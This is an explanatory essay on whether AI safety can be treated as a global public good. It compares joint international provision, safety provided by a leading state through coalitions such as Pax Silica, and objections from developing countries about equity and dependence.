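The claim that states can reuse safety knowledge is stronger, since a published testing method works as well in Shanghai as in London. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that the researchers, money and compute needed to produce such knowledge are rival and excludable. They also expect new techniques to spread even when a company tries to protect them, because AI safety researchers usually publish openly. But open publication is a custom that companies or governments could abandon.

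### The Oxford and Carnegie report

The study by Blomquist and colleagues appeared in March 2025. Its 16 co-authors include researchers from Oxford University, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tsinghua University and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. They recommend no specific policies and say that not every co-author agrees with every point.

A public good is different from the tools used to provide it. A stable climate, for example, is a public good, and an agreement to cut emissions is a tool for providing it. Similarly, safe AI systems can benefit everyone even though the owners of the tests and data centres that help make them safe can refuse access. So a state can want the world to be safer and still keep its best safety tools to itself.

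Blomquist and colleagues describe three layers of shared goods and tools. The technical layer consists of safe and reliable systems, and the evaluation tools and safety protocols that states can share. People have to build and update these, unlike clean air. Some of the research behind them also makes AI more capable, which discourages rivals from sharing it.

The knowledge layer is scientific understanding of what AI can do and how it fails. It grows more valuable as more people add to it, but a few institutions and regions hold most of the expertise. The institutional layer contains rules and procedures, such as a plan for responding to an AI accident. Any government can copy the plan, but it needs trained staff to carry it out, and an inspector working in one country is unavailable to others.

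Proponents argue that calling AI safety a global public good gives governments a reason to coordinate that appeals to their own interests as well as the world's. They also see it as support for public spending, because neither the market nor any single government will supply enough safety. Finally, they say negotiators can look to institutions and funding arrangements that other fields, such as climate policy and public health, have tried.

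Calling AI safety a global public good does not change a government's incentive to free-ride, because it does not change what the state gains or gives up. Blomquist and colleagues list how far the language of global public goods has driven collective action in other fields as a question for further research. The practical value of that language is therefore unproven, even if the economic reasoning behind it is sound.

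They also doubt that cooperation has to begin with a worldwide agreement. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led the United States to improve its own safety rules, which later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed similarly. Rivals could likewise start with domestic rules and make them compatible later. This keeps responsibility clear at each stage, but it relies on early accidents being small enough to learn from. The same researchers warn that adding safety measures after deployment will probably be much harder, so a gradual approach could be too slow for the most dangerous systems.

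### Different ideas of the shared good

Several groups have called for joint action on AI as a public good, but they have different goods in mind. The table draws on Blomquist and colleagues for the Manhattan Declaration, the Chinese working report and the United Nations report.

| Document | Who drew it up | What the shared good is |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese working report on AI safety as global public goods, July 2024 | Government and academic institutions | Governance skills and practices |
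| Venice statement, IDAIS, September 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | Safety measures and ways to verify them |
| Manhattan Declaration, September 2024 | 21 AI researchers and policy specialists | Scientific understanding of AI |
| *Governing AI for Humanity*, September 2024 | A UN advisory body of 39 experts | Pooled knowledge, standards and national capacity |
| World Internet Conference report, November 2025 | A Beijing writing team with Chinese and foreign contributors | A UN-centred system of governance, with common testing tools |

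The Venice scientists define the public good most narrowly and give the most detailed plan for supplying it. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS, 2024) asks states to set up authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents at home. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on model registration, incident reporting and "tripwires", warning signs that call for action. Before deploying a model above a certain level of capability, a developer would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe, and submit it to independent audit. Governments and philanthropists would fund research into safety and verification.

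Published versions of the statement differ on how much they should pay. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, calls for the research funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* has a target of one third. Either would be a large sum. If only half of the $285.9 billion privately invested in American AI in 2025 went to research and development, a third of that half would be nearly $48 billion.

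The Chinese working report, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, covers reliability and fairness as well as safety. In this view, governments benefit from learning how others regulate AI, and a good practice remains just as useful when another country adopts it. The UN advisory body went further and proposed an international scientific panel, an exchange for AI standards, a network for training officials and a global fund to help poorer countries catch up. The General Assembly has since decided to create the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that all 193 member states took part in the dialogue's first session in Geneva in July 2026.

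The World Internet Conference report also puts the UN at the centre. It warns of a "barrel effect", in which a gap in one country's regulation can expose everyone, just as a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. In public goods theory, this makes safety a weakest-link good. The report's proposed remedies include joint tests of frontier models and an emergency procedure through which states could suspend dangerous research.

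The report also criticises export controls and calls for international rules on compute, data and algorithms. The United States could accept much of the Venice plan and still restrict chip sales to China, but such rules would make those restrictions much harder to keep. Defining the shared good more broadly can therefore make it harder for rivals to agree, because each side may have to give up more.

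Safety is also easier for rivals to share than AI itself, because a state can share a method for testing models without sharing the models. The signatories of the Manhattan Declaration wanted to promote AI as a global public good, and *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) argued that the world should manage transformative AI as one. Today's leading models do not fit the economic definition of a public good, because their developers can refuse access. Making them public goods would require companies or governments to give up that power.

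The documents agree that states should cooperate, but the same people helped to produce several of them. Bengio took part in the Venice meeting, backed the Manhattan Declaration and chairs the International AI Safety Report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University co-wrote the Oxford and Carnegie report and co-led the World Internet Conference programme that produced its report. This overlap makes the agreement among the documents weaker evidence of a wide consensus. Still, Chinese and Western specialists have settled on common proposals more than once. A statement from IDAIS (2023) had already called AI safety a global public good and asked for public and private money to support it.

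Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, compares the Venice meeting with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. He credits those talks with influencing several arms control agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison suggests that scientists can make it easier for rivals to agree, but governments had to negotiate the treaties. None of the documents in the table is binding on any state.

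### A joint research project

Scientists could also work together in one institution. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international nuclear fusion experiment. It would have its own compute and engineers, and get access to advanced models through agreements with their developers. Leading researchers would study how to make AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. Governments could run the project as they run CERN, but companies and charities could also take part.

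Ho and colleagues justify the project in terms of public goods. They expect AI safety to be underfunded by default, and the project would give states one place to contribute. It would publish its safety findings for everyone, while member states could jointly own its other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. The project would produce both a public good and a club good, so a state that could read the safety research for free would still have a reason to join and pay.

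The plan has two difficulties that its proposers acknowledge. It could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, where their advice may do the most good, though joint appointments would reduce this problem. Developers also have good reason to refuse researchers close access to a model, because someone who can examine it closely may be able to copy it or learn how to build one like it.

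Ho and colleagues suggest giving each researcher only as much access as the work requires. People who design tests can often send questions to a model over the internet without having a copy. Those who study a model's internal workings need its trained parameters, but they may be able to use an older, less sensitive model. These precautions would allow some joint research between rivals, but they would not help much with dangers that appear only in the newest systems, where joint research would matter most.

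Admitting only friendly states would make the models easier to protect, but the project would then produce safety research without bringing rivals together. Ho and colleagues expected risk-conscious actors such as the American and British governments to start the project and widen its membership later. They left open whether the project would be the most effective way to make technical progress.

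### A report that states already produce together

The International AI Safety Report, which anyone can read, is a small public good that many states already support. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for a regular review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which appeared in February 2026.

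Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts of the report. The independent experts have full control of its contents, and the panel endorses no particular policy, so backing the report commits a government to very little. Britain does more than the others, since it commissioned the 2026 edition and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The governments look rather like one of Olson's privileged groups, with Britain bearing much of the cost.

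Support seems to have fallen between the editions, though probably by less than the published figures suggest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by an international group of scientists, reports that 33 governments backed the first edition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that 29 national governments backed the second. But Bengio and colleagues count 29 countries and list the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) separately. If the earlier figure included those three organisations, the number of countries fell only from 30 to 29.

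The United States backed the first edition of the report but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when the second came out. China nominated a panel member for the second edition, as did Britain and the EU.

The report is still useful as a source of information after the American decision, because the experts finished it and American officials can read it like anyone else. The decision did more to reduce its value as a basis for negotiation. Chinese and American diplomats could agree on limits for AI more easily if both governments had already accepted the same account of the dangers, and a report that only one of them backs does not establish such an account. The decision also makes costlier forms of joint provision look less likely. A government that will not endorse a scientific review is unlikely to pay for a shared laboratory, unless the laboratory offers it something that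 the review did not.

### Who should pay

The fact that everyone benefits from AI safety does not settle who should pay how much for it. In the earlier example, the two states acting together spend 400 in total, and each receives a benefit of 400. Each will accept the deal as long as, after paying its share, it has more than the 150 it would have had by acting separately. One state could therefore pay anything between 150 and 250, with the other paying the rest, and both would still gain.

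The best way to share the cost also depends on how contributions combine. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough in proving software safe would be a best-shot good, so it would make sense to concentrate money on the most promising teams. Basic monitoring is closer to a weakest-link good. Every country where people develop or use AI would need it, so rich states might do well to pay for it in poor ones. Common standards for assessing safety need broad participation, because developers could otherwise move to countries with looser rules.

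Blomquist and colleagues raise a more serious concern. A handful of companies and states create most of the risk, and calling safety a global public good could weaken the pressure on them to act. If everyone is responsible for safety, a leading developer can present its precautions as a favour to the world and ask others to help pay for them.

Supporters of joint provision can fairly reply that AI developers can be responsible for the safety of their own systems while states jointly fund work that no developer has enough reason to do, such as finding ways for one country to check whether another is keeping its promises. A clean river is a public good for the towns along it, but the factory upstream should still pay to stop its own pollution. The towns might reasonably share the cost of testing the water.

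The Venice scientists divide the work similarly. Developers would have to prove that their systems are safe and open them to auditors, and the shared funds would pay for independent research. The World Internet Conference report would also have the leading developers assess frontier models, while the people those models affect would keep a right to supervise. Neither plan would impose equal duties on unequal participants, but poorer countries have further objections about fairness.

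This division leaves a problem with the developers' own research. Blomquist and colleagues note that companies may invest less in safety if they bear the costs but have to share the results. Public money could fund research that is useful to everyone, but governments would need a way to distinguish it from work the company should have done anyway.

The reply also assumes that someone will hold the developers to their duties. Their home governments are best placed to do this, but a government racing a rival may prefer to be lenient. One possible answer, included in the Venice statement, is for other states to open their markets only to companies that meet global safety standards. The threat of exclusion works only if a company wants to sell in those markets and buyers there can do without its models.

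## The case that a leading state should provide safety from strength

*Provision by the leader* is the view that the leading state or its coalition should supply AI safety from a position of strength. Today that state is the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. A government that takes this view may still talk to its rivals, but it does not wait for their agreement before acting.

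A large, rich country may have so much to lose in a catastrophe that it gains by paying for safety even if no other country contributes, which would make the world's states a privileged group in Olson's sense. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If a disaster would destroy a tenth of one year's output, cutting the yearly chance of that disaster by one percentage point is worth about $30 billion a year to the United States. Nobody knows the probabilities, but a country of that size could justify a lot of safety research out of self-interest.

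Safety also takes time. A leader twelve months ahead could spend five months testing a new model and repairing its faults and still be seven months ahead, whereas a developer level with its rival would fall five months behind. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for a US lead of a year or two rather than a month or two, so that the United States could give up part of it if safety required. The lead must also be secure, because a rival that steals a model's trained parameters catches up at once.

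A leading state that controls key inputs can influence developers abroad. For example, it could sell advanced chips only to data centres that accept inspection, or only to companies that test their models before release. The United States would need partners to do this, since foreign companies control several chokepoints in chip production.

Advocates also doubt that a rival would keep its promises. Suppose the United States and China agree to delay a risky kind of training. The United States gains 2 if both keep the agreement, and loses 10 if it waits while China secretly goes ahead. If *p* is the probability that China complies, the agreement is worth 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) to the United States, which is positive only when *p* is above about 83 percent. Inspections could raise *p*, and early detection could reduce the loss. Without them, each country would have to trust its rival a great deal.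 By contrast, a state's spending on its own precautions brings some benefit whatever its rival does.

### Who makes the argument

US officials argue mostly for staying ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September 2026 he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that winning the AI race means having the best technology, making American-led systems the global default and securing supply chains. He did not include safety among these goals.

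Helberg briefly addressed safety in June 2026. He said the government saw danger mainly in threats to infrastructure and cyber security, and that it carefully managed the release of the most advanced models so that attackers could not use them against America's partners. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals that month. According to Anthropic, the department feared that the models could fall into the wrong hands.

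That order is a good example of what a leading state can do alone, without a treaty. It may have kept dangerous tools from some attackers, but it also applied to citizens of allied countries, so foreign companies lost tools they could have used to defend themselves.

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with countries that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing. Amodei's main aim in this part of the essay was to protect democracy, though a coalition with that much power could also set safety rules.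 Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in restricting their supply of chips.

A more economic version starts from the difficulty of checking what AI systems do. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as compute grows, while the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people with limited time and experience. Many tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Companies can still profit by deploying unchecked systems because other people bear part of the harm.

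Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund the means of checking AI as a public good and to hold companies liable for the harm their systems cause. Their strategies for policymakers also include "alignment across democracies". Democracies could combine these ideas by allowing AI products into their markets only with proof of safety, much as the Venice scientists suggested.

Suppose a company can earn 10 from a new model and would have to spend 3 to check it properly. If it skips the check, it expects to lose 1 through accidents, while other people lose 7. The company makes 9 without the check and 7 with it, so it skips the check. Suppose a coalition of countries that accounts for a share *s* of the company's sales then refuses unchecked models. If the company still skips the check, it makes 10(1 − *s*) − 1, which is less than 7 once *s* is above 0.2. So a coalition with little more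 than a fifth of the company's sales could get it to do the check. But the rule would have almost no effect on a Chinese company that sells mainly in China, or on a military laboratory that sells nothing.

### Pax Silica

The United States has already organised a coalition around the AI supply chain. It launched Pax Silica in Washington on December 12, 2025, to secure the chain from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia as the other countries at the launch. The Netherlands, home of ASML, had not signed the declaration when Science|Business published *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* in January 2026, but it joined in June.

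The declaration imposes few definite obligations and contains no deadlines, inspections or penalties. Its signatories intend to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, cooperate on screening foreign investment and protect sensitive technology. They also say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

By August 2026 the group had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. It differs from the coalition of democracies that Amodei had in mind, since Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan belong to it and Canada does not. Its membership depends more on supply chains than on political systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers see it as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

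The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU in June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Before signing, it planned to ask the United States to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. It had also assured member states that the declaration was "not legally binding" and would leave the EU free to make its own regulations and export controls. Signing therefore gave the EU no new safety duties and did not require it to weaken its existing rules.

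At the June summit, 35 economies signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. The signatories supported "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research on energy and minerals, and more investment in data centres. Helberg told reporters that governments should focus on AI's opportunities rather than on restricting it. According to Brussels Report (2026), he also presented Pax Silica as an alternative to initiatives such as the UN's Global Digital Compact.

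One of the group's projects, Pax Pass, could still become useful for safety. The project, which will start in Panama, would speed trusted shipments of AI goods through ports by checking and approving cargo in advance. Bean suggests that its tracking data could help governments enforce export controls on chips. The same data could help them identify who is assembling enough compute to train a dangerous model, though that is not the project's stated purpose. Pax Pass was still a pilot in August, and Bean found few tangible results from Pax Silica as a whole.

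### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The US State Department lists ten governments: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Financial Times reported nine, according to EconoTimes's *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The newspaper's list, as given in InternetUA's *Дев'ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), omits Singapore.

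The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's press release. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components and knowledge whose theft could give an adversary a military advantage or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems whose disruption could cut off supplies.

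The signatories also affirmed that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". Protecting technology is partly a weakest-link good, because a thief can copy a secret from whichever partner guards it worst. But the benefits go mainly to the members, since a secret chip design preserves their advantage and does little for anyone else's safety.

Five working groups would turn the declaration into policy. They would cover innovation-friendly regulation, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure hubs for trade, and the security and resilience of "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The last group could take up safety testing if its members wished. So far the declaration has produced no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

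Six days earlier, nine governments had signed a different agreement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The signatories were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, along with nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States did not sign. The table compares the declaration with the three American-led texts.

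| Text | Main subject | Closest it comes to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Supply chains and investment | A statement that "trustworthy systems" are essential |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | Growth and innovation | Support for "secure and trusted AI ecosystems" |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Protection of technology and infrastructure | A working group on security and resilience |
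| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Safety of frontier models | Common tests, incident reports, and developers' commitments to be able to shut models down |

The American-led texts are about supply security, which overlaps somewhat with safety. Guarding a model against theft can prevent misuse by the thief, and a software failure does less damage when the power grid is resilient. But none of the three texts commits a government to test its own country's models for dangerous behaviour or to tell others when something goes wrong, so a state could follow all three and still release an unsafe system.

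Britain and Japan signed both November declarations, so a country can belong to the American group and still cooperate on safety elsewhere. The Paris text is also vague in places. For instance, its signatories agreed to "explore" whether a mechanism for sharing information about serious incidents would help.

### Whether the leader would slow down

A lead gives a state time to be careful, but the state may use that time to get further ahead. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said that nothing else would matter once China pulled ahead. A government that believes this will not risk its lead for safety, however large the lead or small the risk.

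Competition inside the leading country adds to the problem. An American company may be a year ahead of its Chinese competitors but only a few weeks ahead of another American company. In that case, the incentives that Catalini and colleagues describe push the company to release a system before anyone has properly checked it. The national lead gives the company more time only if the government makes the company's domestic competitors wait too.

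Defenders can reply that a government needs some lead before it can risk imposing such a delay. The June order to Anthropic also showed that a government opposed to regulation would restrict a leading company when it saw a security threat. This is a fair answer to the claim that a leader will never slow down, but it gives less reason to expect delays for safety tests, since the order limited who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to make them safer. A law setting minimum testing times for all domestic developers would be better evidence.

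The lead may also not last as long as the plan requires. InternetUA reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence expect the United States and China to move towards parity in AI, and think China could lead in developing large language models by 2030. America's much larger supply of compute makes that forecast uncertain. But if the gap is closing, the leader has a reason to begin expensive safety work now, while a delay would still leave it ahead.

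### How China sees the coalition

China may regard an American-led coalition such as Pax Silica as an attempt to contain it. When the partnership began, the State Department said it was "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune. But the partnership's original declaration called for networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern", and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the group's aim as competing with China.

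The Government of Lithuania's copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* is a later, milder version. It does not mention countries of concern, and it replaces "coercive dependencies" with "excessive" ones. The change may have made joining easier for new members, but it did not reassure China. 凤凰网 reports that after the San Francisco signing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive groups and called AI the common wealth of humanity. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of blockading the supply chain in the name of security.

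These official objections serve China's commercial interests, so they are weak evidence of what its leaders privately fear. The risk is still real, because if Chinese officials think that safety rules exist to hold their companies back, they have reason to reject even rules that would protect China, and to spend more on suppliers the coalition cannot control.

Supporters of the coalition can point out that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before Pax Silica existed. Trump and Xi Jinping still agreed in September 2026, nine months after Pax Silica began, to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times reported that, days before the San Francisco signing, Bessent said a new dialogue would go ahead in Shenzhen and would include methods for testing models. Fears of containment have not prevented this modest cooperation, though both sides would need much more trust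 to let inspectors into their data centres.

### Careless developers elsewhere

A leading state's own precautions cannot keep it safe if a developer in another country is careless. Suppose American and Chinese developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that would harm both countries. The chance of at least one disaster is about 10 percent. If the United States cuts its own risk to 1 percent, the combined chance falls to about 6 percent, and even eliminating the American risk would leave it at 5 percent. If both countries cut their risk to 1 percent, the combined chance falls to about 2 percent.

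This weakens the claim that the leader will provide enough safety alone. In the example, the United States gains a lot from its first precautions but soon reaches a point where improving Chinese systems would help it more than improving its own.

The leading state has several ways to reduce the risk from abroad. It can use its best models to find and repair flaws in widely used software, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, so that a careless release elsewhere does less damage. It can also restrict the compute available to developers who refuse safety conditions. These restrictions would help more against a system that needs a large new data centre than against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. China would probably see them as further containment.

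The leader would lose less goodwill by publishing its safety methods. A developer in Shanghai could adopt them without joining a coalition or accepting American authority. But the leader could not make the developer use them. To know whether the developer had, it would need the kind of access that people who want the leader to provide safety doubt a rival would grant.

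## The case that shared-good language hides unequal power

Joint provision and provision by the leader both leave the main decisions to states that build frontier models. Most states build none and use AI made elsewhere, mainly in the United States and China, but they too would suffer if one of those systems caused a disaster. Some of their governments, along with scholars and campaigners who argue on their behalf, object to describing AI safety as a good for everyone. They think this description hides an unequal relationship in which a few states write the rules and can cut off the others' access to AI.

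These critics can accept that safety is a public good. They dispute who decides what safety means and who pays for it.

### The equity argument

A few countries create most of the risk from advanced AI, but every country is exposed to it. According to Epoch AI, the United States and China have received about 82 percent of the AI compute added since 2022. Compute is a rough measure of risk, but Kenya and Bolivia would probably be small contributors under a better measure too.

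Uniform safety requirements could therefore cost the most, relative to income, in the countries that did least to cause the problem. If a treaty made every developer spend $10 million on independent tests before releasing a model, a frontier developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue. A Kenyan company with yearly revenue of $20 million, which adapts a small open-weight model to answer farmers' questions in Swahili, would spend half of its revenue. The tests would delay a useful product and do very little for safety abroad.

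The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, raised these concerns at the UN in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. It asked for "interoperability, not uniformity", so that national rules would work together without being identical. It also asked for a real role in setting safety standards and money to build the institutions that test AI systems.

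Few developing countries impose heavy duties on their own developers today. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), 78 percent of responsible-AI frameworks in Global South countries are non-binding, compared with 42 percent in developed economies. So the equity argument is mostly a warning about future rules, though a company that sells into the European Union already has to follow laws its own government had no part in writing.

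Some critics compare the AI economy with colonial trade, in which colonies supplied labour and raw materials and had little control over the terms. In July 2026 two networks of civil society groups from developing countries said that AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development" (Lean 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*). They pointed to the workers who help train AI models and to the minerals, land, energy and water that the industry takes from poorer countries.

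The comparison describes some of these relationships well, but supplying materials does not by itself make a country weak. China has power as a supplier of rare earths because its customers cannot quickly buy them elsewhere. A country whose workers label data has much less power, since a company can move that work to another country within weeks.

The critics also dispute what counts as safety. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* finds that governments increasingly regulate AI safety, but mostly through technical safeguards that leave many harms to people unaddressed. A definition limited to cross-border accidents, misuse and loss of control leaves out low pay for data workers and discrimination by a welfare office. A narrow definition is practical for negotiators because rivals can agree more easily on a short list. But a government whose citizens suffer mainly from the omitted harms has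 little reason to spend scarce money on preventing the harms on the list.

In a 2021 global poll cited by the Carnegie Endowment, distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries, which suggests that poorer countries do not simply want fewer safeguards.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for giving excluded states a say may be effectiveness, because a regime against actors who can move or hide their location has to be global. A state that had no say in the rules may not bother to report incidents, and it may welcome a developer that left another country to avoid those rules.

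### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate negotiators faced a similar problem. Under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992), countries should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every country has a duty, but those duties vary with how much each country has contributed to climate change and how much it can do about it. Developed countries are supposed to act first and help pay for action elsewhere.

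Treaties have applied this idea in different ways. The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits only for developed countries. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits if they used little of the harmful chemicals. A fund later helped these countries pay for substitutes.

The two civil society networks want governments to apply the principle to AI. Lean reports that they ask for support for locally led AI infrastructure and for a "global facility for public compute" that researchers in developing countries could use. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, similarly proposes a hub for AI training and technology transfer in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, modelled on the UN Climate Technology Centre and Network.

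Those proposals mostly concern help for poorer countries. The table shows what the two tests from climate law, contribution and capability, might require of different states.

| State | Contribution to the risk | Ability to reduce it | Likely duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home of a frontier developer (United States, China) | High, because its companies build and release the models | High | Require tests before release, warn other states of incidents, pay most of the cost of shared research |
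| Chip supplier (Taiwan) | Indirect, because its products make training possible | High for tracking chips, lower for testing models | Record where large shipments go and report suspicious orders |
| Importing state (Kenya) | Low | Low without help | Report local incidents, protect its own networks and refuse to shelter unsafe developers |

In return, the importing state would receive warnings, training and money. The developer's home state would pass its duties on to the developer mostly through domestic law, as states do when they impose emission limits on power companies.

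The chip supplier is the hardest case. Climate accounting assigns emissions to the country that burns the fuel, so emissions from Saudi oil burned in Japan count as Japan's. By the same rule, Taiwan would not be responsible for a model that an American company trained in Texas on Taiwanese chips. Taiwan's duties would come almost entirely from its ability to help, since its companies know who orders the chips and could keep records at little cost.

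States would also disagree about how to calculate each state's contribution. If they divided a yearly safety fund of $1 billion by shares of new compute, the United States would pay $720 million and China $100 million. If they divided it by the size of each economy, the United States would pay about $250 million and China about $170 million. Each country could argue that the rule under which it pays less is fair.

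Climate law has always counted China as a developing country, so the Kyoto Protocol set no limit on its emissions, though China became the world's largest emitter within a decade. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that bound only developed countries. An AI treaty that sorted states by income would probably fail in the same way, because it could give light duties to China, one of the two leading developers of AI.

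States could avoid this by assigning the heaviest duties to any country, rich or poor, where a company trains a model above some level of capability. The Kenyan company in the example would stay exempt, but a frontier developer could not escape its duties by moving to Kenya. Some of the historical argument from climate law would no longer apply, because carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet, whereas a model that its developer has shut down no longer endangers anyone. Past development would matter mainly because it left some countries with more money and expertise.

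### The autonomy argument

A fairer division of duties would still leave importing states dependent on foreign suppliers. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time when it received the June 2026 order to exclude foreign nationals, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A Japanese or Kenyan company that relied on the models lost access because of a decision its own government had no part in.

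*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes a "dependency dilemma" in which a country that relies on foreign AI can be exploited, but one that avoids it falls behind.

A report from Fudan University in Shanghai distinguishes countries that put development first, including most members of the African Union, from countries such as India and Brazil that try to shape AI on their own terms. The second group has more to bargain with. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies for middle powers, which are states with real economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI.

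| Strategy | Example | What the state gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | Netherlands | Other countries need its product | Heavy investment in one area, and exposure to trade restrictions |
| Align with one superpower | United Arab Emirates | Privileged access to chips and models | Little room for manoeuvre if the superpower changes its priorities |
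| Share sovereignty with other states | European Union | Greater scale and collective bargaining | Slow decisions, and continued reliance on American cloud companies |
| Hedge by using several suppliers | Japan | The ability to switch | Higher costs, scarce expertise and suspicion from each supplier |

A state that specialises also has to keep control of what it builds. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, which seemed at the time to reflect well on British research. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss and recommends that governments take powers to block such purchases.

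The Emirates got more from aligning with the United States than most countries could. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* argues that they saw the value of their money and energy and persuaded the United States to change its chip export rules. Leicht calls this the only such success by a middle power that is even partly public, and says other governments barely reacted when the Biden administration sorted them into tiers for chip access. A poor country without oil or spare electricity could not copy the Emirati bargain, however well it understood AI.

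Sharing sovereignty would let countries split the largest cost, which is training the model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Several countries could pay for the training together, and each could then run the model at home. According to the proposal, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available to the middle powers, since it includes people who left for American companies and may not return.

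Hardware is a greater difficulty. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, about 0.4 percent of the number Nvidia will produce in 2026. The EU plans several far larger "gigafactories", but Brookings does not expect the first to operate until about mid-2028. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry, will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings. Japan would own the models and the data but would need American permission to replace or expand the hardware.

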